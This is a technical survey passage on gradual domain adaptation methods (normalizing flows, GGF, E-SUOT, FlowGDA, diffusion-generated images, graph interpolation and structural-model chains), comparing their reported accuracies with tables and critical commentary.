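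### Running the flow backwards

Sagawa and Hino (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, designed a flow for cases where only one or two real intermediate domains exist and the gaps between them are too wide for self-training. They used a continuous normalizing flow, in which a neural network supplies the velocity and a second equation tracks the density p of the samples as they move:

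d log p/dt = −Tr(∂v/∂x).

The trace, Tr, measures how fast the field pushes neighbouring samples apart. In one dimension, a field that doubles every distance between samples halves their density.

This flow runs from the target back to the source and then one step further, to a set of round Gaussian clouds with one cloud for each class. Training has two parts:

1. The flow carries labelled source examples to the clouds, and training raises the likelihood that each one lands in the cloud for its own class.
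2. The flow carries unlabelled examples from each later domain back to the domain before it, and training rewards landings where that domain's examples are dense.

The second part needs a density estimate, for which Sagawa and Hino use −d log δ, where d is the number of features and δ is the distance from the landing point to its k-th nearest example. Their method uses no pseudo-labels or self-training. It classifies a target example by carrying it all the way back through the flow and assigning it the class of the nearest cloud.

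The second part doesn't refer to classes, so a target example can land among source examples of the wrong class and still score well. Sagawa and Hino showed this with Block, an artificial data set of five classes that each move sideways. Accuracy on the target was 99.9% with two real intermediate domains and 18.1% without them, which is about what guessing would give.

They also tested where to place a single real intermediate domain when the target digits are rotated by 60 degrees. Placing it at 30 degrees worked best. Placing it near either end, at about 9 or 51 degrees, gave lower average accuracy and more variation between runs, but even the worst placement beat having no intermediate domain.

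The main comparison used one real intermediate domain per data set. For Portraits, this domain held photographs from the 1940s and 1950s, between a source ending in the 1930s and a target from the 1960s. The flow matched or beat gradual self-training, GOAT and GIFT on all five data sets. Sagawa and Hino consider it most useful where the gap is large, as on rotated digits.

The method is practical only for short series of domains, because training with K domains in total requires solving K(K + 1)/2 flow problems, which is 10 for four domains and 210 for twenty. Sagawa and Hino recommend ordinary gradual self-training when many closely spaced domains are available. They also had to compress the data with UMAP first, because normalizing flows are poorly suited to data that fill only a small part of their space.

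### The three terms of GGF

Zhuang, Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow*, wanted a flow that needs only the source and the target. Their method, GGF, moves labelled source samples forward by repeating the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η₁ s(xₜ) + √(2η₁) ξ − η₂ ∇L(xₜ) + η₃ v(xₜ).

The step sizes η₁, η₂ and η₃ set the strength of three influences on each sample.

The first influence is the score s together with the random noise ξ. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the target density, so it points towards places where target examples are more common. If the target is a bell curve centred at 10 with standard deviation 1, the score at x is 10 − x. With η₁ = 0.03, a sample at 0 moves 0.3 towards the target, plus a random shift with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The noise keeps the samples from all converging to 10, so they settle into a spread close to that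 of the target.

The true target density is unknown, so GGF uses a network to estimate its score. It adds noise to target examples and trains the network to predict the direction from each noisy version back to the original.

The second influence is meant to preserve labels. L is a weighted sum of two losses from the current classifier. One is large when the classifier's prediction differs from the sample's original label, and the other is large when the prediction is uncertain. Moving a sample against the gradient of L pushes it away from the decision boundary, on the side of its label.

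The last influence, v, is a rectified flow. GGF draws straight lines between source and target examples and trains a network to predict, from a point on a line, the displacement from the line's start to its end. This produces a smooth drift towards the target, which restrains samples that the noise has moved into regions where the score network is unreliable.

The label term depends on the current classifier, so it can reinforce a wrong route as well as a right one. On the circle, both the score and the label term would push class A samples towards the target group whose true class is B.

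### When GGF stops and how it trains the classifier

Zhuang and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance between the moving samples and the target kept falling when they used only the score and noise. When they added the label term, the distance fell to a minimum and then rose, because the samples began to move away from the decision boundary instead of towards the target. GGF therefore checks the distance at intervals, without using target labels, and stops once it no longer falls. On Portraits and the rotated digits, they also used this distance to guide their choice of step sizes.

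GGF creates a new intermediate domain after a fixed number of updates, α. At each domain, it trains the classifier on the moved samples with their original source labels instead of pseudo-labels. A label therefore becomes wrong only if its sample moves into another class's region, but no later step corrects the error.

Zhuang and colleagues compared carried labels with pseudo-labels on the same generated samples. They kept the total number of updates fixed, so a small α meant many domains. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, pseudo-labels did badly with many domains, as expected if errors accumulate. On Portraits, however, self-training with a lenient confidence threshold did better than carried labels when there were many domains, while carried labels did better when there were fewer. Training the classifier on every domain beat training it only on the last one.

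The error bound for GGF reflects a trade-off in the number of updates. Each update adds to the distance the samples travel, which raises the bound, but the remaining distance to the target shrinks exponentially. The theorem behind this shrinkage covers only the score and noise, and it assumes a strongly log-concave target density, which has a single peak. Data with a separate cluster for each class usually have several peaks, so the bound is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting accuracy.

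### What each term contributes

The main experiments compressed the images with UMAP, using the source labels to help keep the classes apart. Target accuracies for digits rotated by up to 45 or 60 degrees, and for Portraits, were:

| Method | Real intermediate data | Portraits | 45 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | No | 76.5% | 57.1% | 37.5% |
| Self-training on the target | No | 77.0% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
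| GOAT | No | 83.2% | 61.5% | 46.3% |
| Continuous normalizing flow | No | 84.6% | 62.6% | 42.2% |
| GGF | No | 86.2% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| Gradual self-training | Four domains | 81.5% | 66.5% | 56.9% |

GGF beat the other methods that had no real intermediate data, and its lead was largest at 60 degrees. The normalizing flow also improved on the source model in every column, so it can help without intermediate domains, even though it collapsed on Block.

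Zhuang and colleagues then removed terms from the update:

| Terms in the update | Portraits | 45 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and noise | 82.7% | 66.2% | 47.0% |
| Score, noise and label term | 84.0% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Score, noise and rectified flow | 84.6% | 67.5% | 50.8% |
| All | 86.2% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

The label term helped most at 60 degrees, where adding it to the score and noise terms raised accuracy by 6.2 points. But accuracy is sensitive to its strength. On Portraits, accuracy fell from 86.4% at the default setting to 74.5% when the label step was 1.5 times its default, and to 79.0% when the score step was a quarter of its default. Both changes let the label term dominate, so that samples avoid the boundary without approaching the target. Scaling the rectified-flow step anywhere from a quarter to four times its default changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

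GGF is slower than GOAT, but neither took long on these compressed data. On the 45-degree digits, GGF ran for about 30 seconds, GOAT for 8 and the normalizing flow for 14.

### Replacing the density estimate

GGF depends on its estimate of the target score. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* criticizes this dependence because many densities fit the same finite set of examples, and an inaccurate one can push samples into regions where the target has almost no data. In a toy experiment, samples that followed an estimated score scattered around the target, while a transport map learned directly from examples brought them closer to it. In a follow-up test, most of the other density estimators produced a similar scatter.

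The proposed alternative, E-SUOT (Entropy-regularized Semi-dual Unbalanced Optimal Transport), starts from the same goal as GGF's score term. From the current distribution pₜ, each step looks for a new distribution ρ that

minimises W₂²(ρ, pₜ)/2η + D(ρ, target).

The first part penalises movement. The second, D, is a divergence measuring how much ρ still differs from the target. Calculating D directly would require densities, but the dual problem replaces it with a learned function w, which assigns a value to each point in feature space. The dual uses only averages of w over examples, so it can be computed without estimating densities.

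Given w, a transport map T sends each sample x to the place that

minimises ‖T(x) − x‖²/2η − w(T(x)).

With η = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the movement cost is the squared distance. Suppose a sample at 0 could move to 1, which has value 2, or to 3, which has value 5. The net costs are 1 − 2 = −1 and 9 − 5 = 4, so the sample moves to 1, where the net cost is lower. The next step learns a new w and a new map from there. The experiments on Portraits and rotated digits used five such maps to carry the samples across.

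In the plain dual problem, w and T have to train against each other, which is unstable. The best map may not even be unique. If a source cluster lies halfway between two equal target clusters, a sample in the middle has two equally good destinations. E-SUOT adds an entropy penalty, as the Sinkhorn algorithm does for transport plans, and the problem then reduces to

minimise E[f*(−w(y))] + ε E[log E exp((w(y) − ‖y − x‖²/2η)/ε)],

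where x is a current sample, y is a target example, E is an average over examples, ε is the strength of the penalty and f* is a function determined by the chosen divergence. Only w appears in this problem, and under standard conditions it has a single solution. E-SUOT finds w first and trains T afterwards. The classifier then trains on the moved samples with their source labels, as in GGF.

E-SUOT has no equivalent of GGF's label term. Its maps do not use labels, and the method assumes that a sample's label stays correct as the sample moves, which the paper lists as a limitation. The only safeguard is the penalty on long moves, which does not rule out label switching.

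### Scores for E-SUOT and its ablations

E-SUOT used no real intermediate data. Its experiments included a new run of GGF on the same UMAP features:

| Run | Portraits | 45 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SUOT | 86.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |
| GGF, new run | 83.4% | 57.7% | 40.8% |
| GGF, as first published | 86.2% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

E-SUOT beats the new run by 3 points on Portraits and by at least 10 on the digits. Compared with the scores Zhuang and colleagues published, it is level on Portraits, and on the digits it is 4.4 points ahead at 45 degrees and 3.2 behind at 60. The objection to density estimation is sound in principle, but these scores don't show how much it matters in practice. At 60 degrees, even the best of these runs misclassifies nearly half of the target digits, so many samples probably ended up in the wrong class.

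Accuracy depends heavily on the entropy penalty. Training w and T against each other instead gave 74.8% on Portraits. On the 45-degree digits, it lowered accuracy by 28% in relative terms, to about 52%, below the unadapted model's 58.4%. Replacing E-SUOT's Kullback–Leibler divergence with the χ² divergence lowered accuracy on Portraits to 79.8%.

The best penalty strength differs between data sets. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* used 0.1 for Portraits, 0.01 for the 45-degree digits and 0.005 for the 60-degree digits, and recommends validating on the target data set. A real application would have no target labels to validate with.

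"Unbalanced" in the method's name means that the moved samples need not reproduce the target distribution exactly. This helps when the class proportions change. In a test on Portraits, one of the two classes made up 63% of the source, and its share of the target varied:

| Share in the target | Source model | Balanced version | E-SUOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4% | 55.4% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 56.7% | 79.8% |
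| 70% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 84.0% |
| 100% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% |

The balanced version must fill every part of the target, so it sends some samples to the other class when the class shares of source and target differ. At 70%, close to the source share, it still did worse than no adaptation, so mismatched class proportions don't explain all of its problems.

### Starting from better features

Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs. Each style can serve as source or target for any other, which makes twelve tasks, and no real data lie between the styles. Both GGF and E-SUOT ran on features from encoders that other adaptation methods had already trained, including FixBi and CoVi. Average accuracies over the twelve tasks were:

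| Encoder | Before GGF | After GGF | Before E-SUOT | After E-SUOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 62.4% | 64.9% | – | – |
| MSTN | 67.4% | 71.3% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| RSDA | 70.9% | 73.1% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| FixBi | – | – | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| CoVi | 73.1% | 73.6% | 73.1% | 73.5% |

The gains are small where the encoder has already brought the domains close together, and with CoVi they are also uneven. E-SUOT raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the art-to-clip-art task but lowered it by 2.3 points on the clip-art-to-products task. A new run of GGF on CoVi features averaged 72.9%, slightly below CoVi alone, so the half-point gains at the bottom of the table could easily depend on who ran the experiment.

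Zhuang and colleagues found a larger improvement on VisDA-2017, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real photographs. GGF raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 77.6% with RSDA features. Nearly all the gain in average accuracy per class came from pictures of people, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 70.0%.

### Flow matching between real domains

FlowGDA, from Huang and colleagues, requires intermediate domains to be given in the right order, so it does not fill a gap between source and target itself. Every score in its main comparison relies on those given domains.

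For two neighbouring domains, FlowGDA pairs a feature vector z₀ from the first with a vector z₁ from the second and picks a random time t between 0 and 1. The point on the straight line between them is zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, and a sample moving along this line at constant speed has velocity z₁ − z₀. The flow-matching loss is

the average of ‖u(zₜ, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖² over pairs and times,

where u is the network's predicted velocity. This is ordinary regression, so training does not have to follow any sample along its path, as a continuous normalizing flow must.

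FlowGDA also gives the network the destination z₁ and the positions of both domains in the series. Given z₁, the correct velocity is (z₁ − zₜ)/(1 − t), the remaining displacement divided by the remaining time, so the network does not determine which examples are paired. The training objective pairs examples that have the same index in two batches, regardless of class.

FlowGDA protects labels with a second flow, which runs from the labelled source to the current domain. It moves each source example part of the way along this flow and requires a frozen copy of the source classifier to predict the example's original label. The distance moved grows from zero to the full displacement during training. FlowGDA alternates between training the velocity networks and training the encoder, then goes on to the next pair of domains.

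With the full series of domains, FlowGDA reached 97.0% on Rotated MNIST, 99.2% on Color-Shift MNIST, 87.6% on Portraits and 76.1% on Cover Type. Removing the label loss lowered accuracy the most on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Using only the flow between neighbouring domains, without the one from the source, lowered it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Too high a weight on the label loss also reduced accuracy. On Portraits, accuracy was 84.8% without the label loss, 87.6% at the default weight of 0.1 and 86.0% at a weight of 0.5.

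### How many domains FlowGDA needs, where and in what order

Huang and colleagues varied the number of real intermediate domains, then rearranged the full series:

| Intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 99.2% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
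| 6 | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Full series, neighbours swapped | 95.6% | 98.0% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Full series, random order | 92.8% | 94.7% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Full series, reversed | 90.7% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 69.2% |

Two intermediate domains gave most of the benefit on the digits, while results on Portraits kept improving with up to six. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but on Cover Type a single intermediate domain lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Bad placement of that domain might explain the drop, although they did not test placement on that data set.

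The bottom of the table shows how much FlowGDA depends on the order of the real domains. With the domains in random order, it did about as well as with none, and with them in reverse order, it did worse than with none on every data set. It lost only 1.2 to 2.2 points when neighbouring domains were swapped, so an approximate order, such as one from IDOL, might be good enough.

To test where an intermediate domain should go, Huang and colleagues placed one between upright digits and digits rotated by 60 degrees. As in Sagawa and Hino's experiment, the best position was near 30 degrees, and a badly placed domain was better than none.

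The 92.6% on Rotated MNIST without intermediate domains is far above the other flows, which reached at most 72.1% without real intermediate data. The section "How do generated domains compare with real ones?" discusses whether such scores can be compared.

### Early steps and late steps

Huang and colleagues also divided the series into early, middle and late steps and turned off the flow in each part, one at a time, so that the samples did not move there. On Portraits, accuracy fell by 4.5 points without the early steps, 2.4 without the middle ones and 1.5 without the late ones. The order was the same on Cover Type. They suggest that early errors spread to all later steps.

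E-SUOT shows a similar pattern on Portraits. Training only the first of its five maps gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for training only the last and 86.4% for training all five. This comparison is harder to interpret because untrained maps seem to disturb the samples. With no map trained, accuracy was 58.6%, well below the source model's 71.2%. The design also favors early maps, because every map in E-SUOT is directed toward the final target and the first can cover much of the distance by itself. An early step in FlowGDA only has to reach the next real domain.

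## Can intermediate images, graphs or structures be generated?

Most of the domains generated so far consist of feature vectors, which are hard to check by eye and useful only to the network that produced them. A generated image, graph or bridge design must itself be a usable input, which is harder to achieve. But people can inspect it, and they can use what they know about the subject to decide what belongs between source and target. Some such knowledge is necessary because the source and target alone do not determine a path between them.

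### Translated images

Early work relied on CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate images from one domain to another and back without matched examples. *DLOW* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2018) added an input z, between 0 and 1, that sets how far to translate. One discriminator compares the translated images with source images and another with target images, and training weights their losses by 1 − z and z. A penalty for failing to recover the original image preserves the content of the scene, so the translated image can keep its source labels.

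The source was street scenes from the video game GTA5, and the target was Cityscapes, a dataset of photographs from European cities. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes. Training on the original game images gave an mIoU of 36.6, fully translated images gave 40.7, and images translated by random amounts gave 42.3. The network was trained on all amounts of translation at once, so the result supports using varied images but does not test a gradual order.

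*Progressive Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2019) tested whether adapting in sequence helps, using fully translated source images as a single intermediate domain. On the shift from Cityscapes to daytime images from another driving dataset, the average detection score was 21.2 without translated images and 23.7 with them as extra training data. Adapting first to the translated images and then to the target gave 24.3, so the sequence added only 0.6 over using the same images as extra data.

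### Scaling an adapter in a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, often guided by text. A low-rank adapter changes such a model cheaply. It leaves each large weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + α B A.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The scale α can be changed after training. At 0 the model has its original weights, at 1 it has the full adaptation, and values in between give partly adapted images.

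Chopra, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Diffusion-Guided Source Data Generation*, used this scale to make intermediate domains when the source model is available but its training data are not. Their method has four stages:

1. The source model labels the target images, and the method keeps the labels that look most reliable.
2. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, learns a new "word" for each class from the target images.
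3. Further training adjusts the adapter until the source model classifies the generated images confidently and its internal statistics resemble those from its own training. These images replace the missing source data.
4. Different values of α produce intermediate images, on which two networks train as in FixBi.

Chopra and colleagues' method averaged 93.7% accuracy on Office-31. When they kept the generated source images but adapted with ordinary FixBi or CoVi, accuracy was 90.1% with FixBi and 90.2% with CoVi, so the diffusion-based intermediate images seem to add about 3.5 points. Without the first stage's selection of reliable labels, accuracy fell to 75.1%, slightly below the 76.1% of an unadapted network.

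The evidence from larger data sets is less clear. The published average for Office-Home is 79.5%, but the twelve task scores average 79.1%, almost the same as the best competitor's 79.0%. On VisDA-2017, the published average is 86.3%, but the class scores in the same table average 90.0%.

Most of the outside knowledge here comes from Stable Diffusion, which has already learned from other images what a bicycle or a desk lamp looks like. The rest comes from the source model. Even with both, the images may still change unevenly from one step to the next, because halving the change in the weights does not necessarily halve the change in the picture.

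Later diffusion methods connect the domains in other ways. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes target images whose labels are unreliable and edits them to better match their assigned classes, while keeping the target style. It repeats this to bring the generated domain closer to the real target domain. *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains one generator for several targets, with a shared branch for content and a separate branch for each target's style.

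### Editing one patch of a street scene

*Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* uses a short description of the target domain instead of target images. Its method, SDGPA, edits labelled Cityscapes images with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions such as "make it rain". Editing a whole street scene at once tends to lose or distort objects, so SDGPA edits square patches at the size the model handles best.

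SDGPA creates the intermediate domain by editing one randomly placed patch of each image and pasting it back, which gives a dry street with a rectangle of rain. It creates the synthetic target domain by dividing each image into patches, editing them all and joining them together. Every image keeps its source labels. The segmentation network trains for 100 passes on the source and intermediate images, then for 65 passes on the intermediate and synthetic target images.

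The mIoU on real images of each target was:

| Target | Source only | SDGPA without intermediate images | SDGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Snow | 40.8 | 47.5 | 47.4 |
| Rain | 39.4 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Fog | 54.5 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Video game | 40.1 | 42.3 | 43.4 |

The intermediate images helped most at night and in rain. They made no difference in snow, where the network overfits sooner to errors in the edited images. Stopping the second stage after 31 passes raised the snow score to 48.4.

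The order also mattered. For rain, SDGPA's two stages gave 48.6, while training on all the images together for 100 passes gave 46.4, hardly better than leaving out the intermediate images. SDGPA's extra training can't alone explain its higher score, because training on the source, intermediate and target images one after another took 200 passes in total and gave only 46.0. Keeping some of the earlier, cleaner images in each stage seems to be important.

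An edited patch goes from the source domain to the target in one step, like the digits in the path that failed for Kumar and colleagues. It can still be useful because its labels come from the source image, so the network doesn't have to predict them.

The written instruction and how the editing model depicts rain or snow determine this path. SDGPA chose how strongly to edit by inspecting sample images, which would be impossible with feature vectors. Some errors remained. In one snow run, the score for riders fell from 2.8 without adaptation to 0.2, and the score for bicycles from 41.5 to 34.0, probably because editing blurred or altered the riders and bicycles.

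### Why two graphs cannot simply be averaged

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. A common task is to predict each node's class, such as a paper's subject, from its own features and those of its neighbours. Two graphs usually have different numbers of nodes, and there is no given correspondence between their nodes.

Even when two graphs have the same number of nodes, the numbering of those nodes is arbitrary. For example, two identical chains of three nodes could be numbered 1–2–3 and 1–3–2. Averaging their edges by node number gives a triangle, with a full edge between 2 and 3 and half-edges between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3.

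The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance solves the matching problem by comparing relations as well as features. For a plan π that matches node i to j and node k to l, its simplest form has the cost

Σ [(1 − α) d(i, j) + α |C(i, k) − C′(j, l)|] πᵢⱼ πₖₗ.

Here d is the difference in features, C and C′ record how nodes are connected in each graph, and α sets the importance of connections. The distance is the lowest cost over all plans. If all nodes in both chains have the same features, matching them by number gives a cost of 4α/9, while matching their middle nodes to each other gives a cost of 0.

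### Two ways to build a path of graphs

GGDA, the method in *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning*, first generates a pool of intermediate graphs and then forms domains from their nodes. To save time, it cuts the source and target into small parts and pairs the parts. Splitting a graph of 10,000 nodes into 100 equal parts reduces an O(n³) computation by a factor of 10,000. GGDA gives priority to pairs that are close in the distance above and whose matching gives each target node a clear source class.

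GGDA generates weighted Fréchet means between each pair of parts. A Fréchet mean is the object with the smallest total squared distance from a given set of objects, which extends the ordinary mean to objects that cannot be added, such as graphs. Shifting the weight from the source part to the target part produces graphs progressively closer to the target.

GGDA builds each domain from individual nodes, which can come from several generated graphs. At each step, it scores the unused nodes in the pool by the classifier's confidence and lowers the scores of nodes far from the current domain in feature space. It then adds the highest-scoring nodes with pseudo-labels and reduces the weight of older nodes whose labels no longer fit the latest model.

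Averaged over its data sets, which include citation networks, blogs and users of the streaming site Twitch, GGDA scored 72.9 and the best competitor 67.9. The researchers tuned it with a fifth of the target labels. They also removed parts of the method and measured the average loss over ten transfers:

| Variant | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Source model without adaptation | 16.1 |
| Self-training without generated graphs | 8.9 |
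| Each generated graph used as a whole domain | 4.7 |
| Random pairing of parts | 1.9 |

The generated graphs therefore account for about half of GGDA's advantage over plain self-training, and the selection of nodes for the other half.

GADGET, from Zeng et al., first aligns the whole source and target graphs. It copies nodes so that there is one for each source-target pair, then averages the aligned features and connections using weights that shift from source to target. The resulting graphs lie exactly on the shortest path under the fused distance. For two graphs of 5,000 nodes each, every intermediate graph would need 25 million nodes, so in practice GADGET uses a smaller approximation. Self-training labels the intermediate graphs.

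Adding GADGET to existing graph adaptation methods raised average accuracy by 6.77 points on airport networks, 3.58 on social networks, 3.43 on citation networks and 36.51 on synthetic graphs. Direct adaptation did better in a few cases, including when there was no shift, because self-training adds errors.

With evenly spaced graphs, the error bound from Zeng et al. has the form

target loss ≤ source loss + aT + b/T,

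where a is the error added by each of the T steps and b grows with the squared distance between the graphs. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.5, the last two terms add up to 0.52 for a direct jump and only 0.20 for five steps. Unlike the bound of He and colleagues, this one can favour several steps without a cap on their size.

The b/T term makes the very strong assumption that a fixed model's loss changes by at most a constant times the squared change in its outputs. When a distance is divided into 100 equal steps, the squares of the steps add up to only 1/100 of the square of the whole distance. If the assumption held all along a continuous path, even an unadapted model would therefore lose almost no accuracy, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for predicting results.

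Neither graph method uses much knowledge of the subject. Both assume that an edge means the same thing in source and target, and that nodes with similar features and connections should be matched. Connections can determine a match when features alone don't, for instance if one class forms a dense cluster in both graphs and the other a sparse one. If the classes have similar connections, their labels can still be swapped.

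### From one bridge to another

Engineers can detect damage in a structure from changes in its vibration, but few structures have labelled examples of damage. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* therefore transfers a damage classifier from one structure to a very different one through a series of computer models of intermediate structures. Engineers also represent structures as graphs, which have distances between them but, in the paper's words, "no points between the points". Varying the models' dimensions and materials creates these points, each with a physical meaning.

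The first test was entirely simulated. The source was a bridge with a 32-metre deck and one support in the middle, and the target had a second support three quarters of the way along. Across the intermediate models, the second support moved into position while its stiffness and mass grew from zero to those of concrete. A simulator can calculate how these intermediate bridges would vibrate, even though nobody could build them.

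The task was to separate healthy from damaged bridges using their first 15 natural frequencies, with added noise, as features. Gradual self-training adapted the classifier from one bridge to the next, with true labels for a fifth of the healthy examples on each new bridge. The researchers tested a linear classifier against one using the geodesic flow kernel, which compares examples across a continuous range of feature subspaces between the two domains.

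| Intermediate bridges | Linear classifier | Geodesic flow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 100% |

The rows with one to four bridges show best-case results, because the researchers used target labels to choose the best of 60 random chains. The last row uses every intermediate bridge, so they didn't have to choose a chain.

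### From a bridge to an aeroplane

The second test had real structures at both ends. The "bridge" was a one-metre aluminium deck on three columns. The "aeroplane" had the same deck and columns, with a fuselage attached and the middle column moved. The researchers struck each structure with a hammer and recorded its vibration when healthy, with a slot in the deck, and with a slot in a column.

They also built 500 computer models, in which the fuselage grew and the middle column moved in small steps. Seven sensors each provided a separate test of the transfer. With the geodesic flow kernel, accuracies on the real aeroplane were:

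| Models between the real structures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61% to 67% |
| 71, 201, 351 and 500 | 100% at six sensors, 36% at one |
| 71, 201, 251, 351 and 500 | 36% to 52% |
| All 500 | 100% at every sensor |

Adding model 251 made the results worse than using no models, whereas even a badly placed domain had helped on rotated digits. Small design changes around model 251 altered the vibrations abruptly, perhaps because the order of the vibration modes changed, so equal design changes did not produce equal changes in the data. The researchers found this difficult region without target labels by checking how closely the main direction of variation in each model's data matched that of the next. Using all 500 models also worked, because it made each step through the region small enough.

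The perfect scores come from a small experiment. The researchers copied each recording ten times with different noise, so the 50 examples of each condition came from only five recordings. They also left out an eighth sensor, where the simulated data for the damaged deck didn't match the data from the real bridge.

In both tests, the engineers set the path by choosing what to vary, and the laws of mechanics determine the data along it. This requires much more outside knowledge than the graph methods use. It also provides the labels, since whoever simulates a damaged bridge knows that it is damaged, though the experiments withheld the damage labels from the classifier. A useful comparison would be a classifier trained directly on labelled simulations of the aeroplane, which would need no chain.

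## How do generated domains compare with real ones?

A generated domain replaces data that nobody collected, so the obvious test is to compare generated domains with real ones on a benchmark that has real intermediate data. The most useful figures for this come from He and colleagues. On each of the four main benchmarks, they varied both the number of given intermediate domains and the number that GOAT generates in each gap from zero to four. They ran every combination five times, which gives 100 average accuracies with 95% confidence intervals.

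### Four generated domains against four given ones

With four intermediate domains of either kind, the classifier reaches the target in five steps. Target accuracies were:

| Benchmark | No intermediate domain | Four generated | Four given | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 50.3% ± 0.7 | 47.5% ± 2.8 | 75.5% ± 2.0 | −11% (−23% to 0%) |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 40.5% ± 5.5 | 79.1% ± 3.0 | 77.4% ± 7.2 | 105% (86% to 132%) |
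| Portraits | 73.3% ± 1.3 | 74.2% ± 2.5 | 82.0% ± 1.4 | 10% (−24% to 41%) |
| Cover Type | 63.0% ± 2.3 | 66.5% ± 2.0 | 67.7% ± 1.7 | 74% (15% to 146%) |

The last column divides the gain from the generated domains by the gain from the given ones. On Cover Type, for example, four generated domains added 3.5 points and four given domains added 4.7, so the generated domains gave 74% of the gain from the given ones. This share is a new calculation from the averages in He et al., who do not report it. The ranges combine their confidence intervals as if all the runs were independent.

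Generated domains recovered the whole gain on Color-Shift MNIST and none of it on Rotated MNIST. On Portraits, they probably recovered less than half of the gain and may have recovered nothing. They helped on Cover Type, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how much of the gain they recovered.

### Why the kind of shift matters

Color-Shift MNIST adds the same amount to every pixel, so each image moves in a straight line. The average of a digit and its shifted copy is exactly the digit at half the shift.

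Optimal transport also finds the right pairs for a shift of this kind. Suppose two points at 0 and 3 both move by 10, to 10 and 13. The squared distances add up to 100 + 100 = 200 for the correct matching and 169 + 49 = 218 for the swapped one. The correct matching has the smallest total however far the points move, provided they all move by the same amount in the same direction. If GOAT worked on raw pixels, its generated domains would be identical to the real ones, but it works on features from a network's second layer, where this is only approximately true. The high score on this benchmark confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but few natural shifts are this simple.

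Rotated digits move along curves instead, which He and colleagues suggest as a reason for GOAT's failure there.

They give no explanation for the other two benchmarks, but the data suggest one for Portraits. The photographs at the two ends show different people, so no photograph has an exact partner. Styles also don't necessarily change steadily. A hairstyle that became popular in the 1940s and disappeared by 1960 would appear in neither the source nor the target, so a method that uses only those two domains would have no examples of it.

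Cover Type consists of measurements rather than images, and the average of two sets of measurements may well describe a plausible place. That would be consistent with the better result on Cover Type, though the gain is too small and uncertain to need much explanation.

### Exchanging generated domains for real ones

The same grids allow another comparison, which avoids dividing one uncertain gain by another. One given domain leaves two gaps, and generating three domains in each makes seven intermediate domains in total. Three given domains leave four gaps, and generating one in each also makes seven. The number of steps is the same, but two of the generated domains have become real:

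| Benchmark | 1 given, 6 generated | 3 given, 4 generated |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 57.1% ± 2.2 | 74.0% ± 1.1 |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 79.3% ± 3.4 | 80.9% ± 6.9 |
| Portraits | 76.8% ± 1.5 | 80.9% ± 1.6 |
| Cover Type | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 68.3% ± 1.4 |

The exchange added 16.9 points on Rotated MNIST and 4.1 on Portraits, but made no measurable difference on the other two benchmarks. The benchmarks fell into the same two groups as before, so the pattern does not depend on one unlucky set of runs without given domains.

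### Generating between real domains

GOAT's failure on rotated digits disappears when it has real domains to work between. With four given domains, accuracy rose from 75.5% without generated domains to 86.4% with three generated in each gap. That was the best of the four settings He and colleagues tried, and the average over all four was 84.2%. The next table uses such averages, to avoid rewarding a lucky setting. It shows how many points generation added for each number of given domains:

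| Given domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | +27.6 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +25.5 | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| 2 | +6.8 | +18.0 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| 3 | +7.6 | +13.5 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| 4 | +8.7 | +12.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

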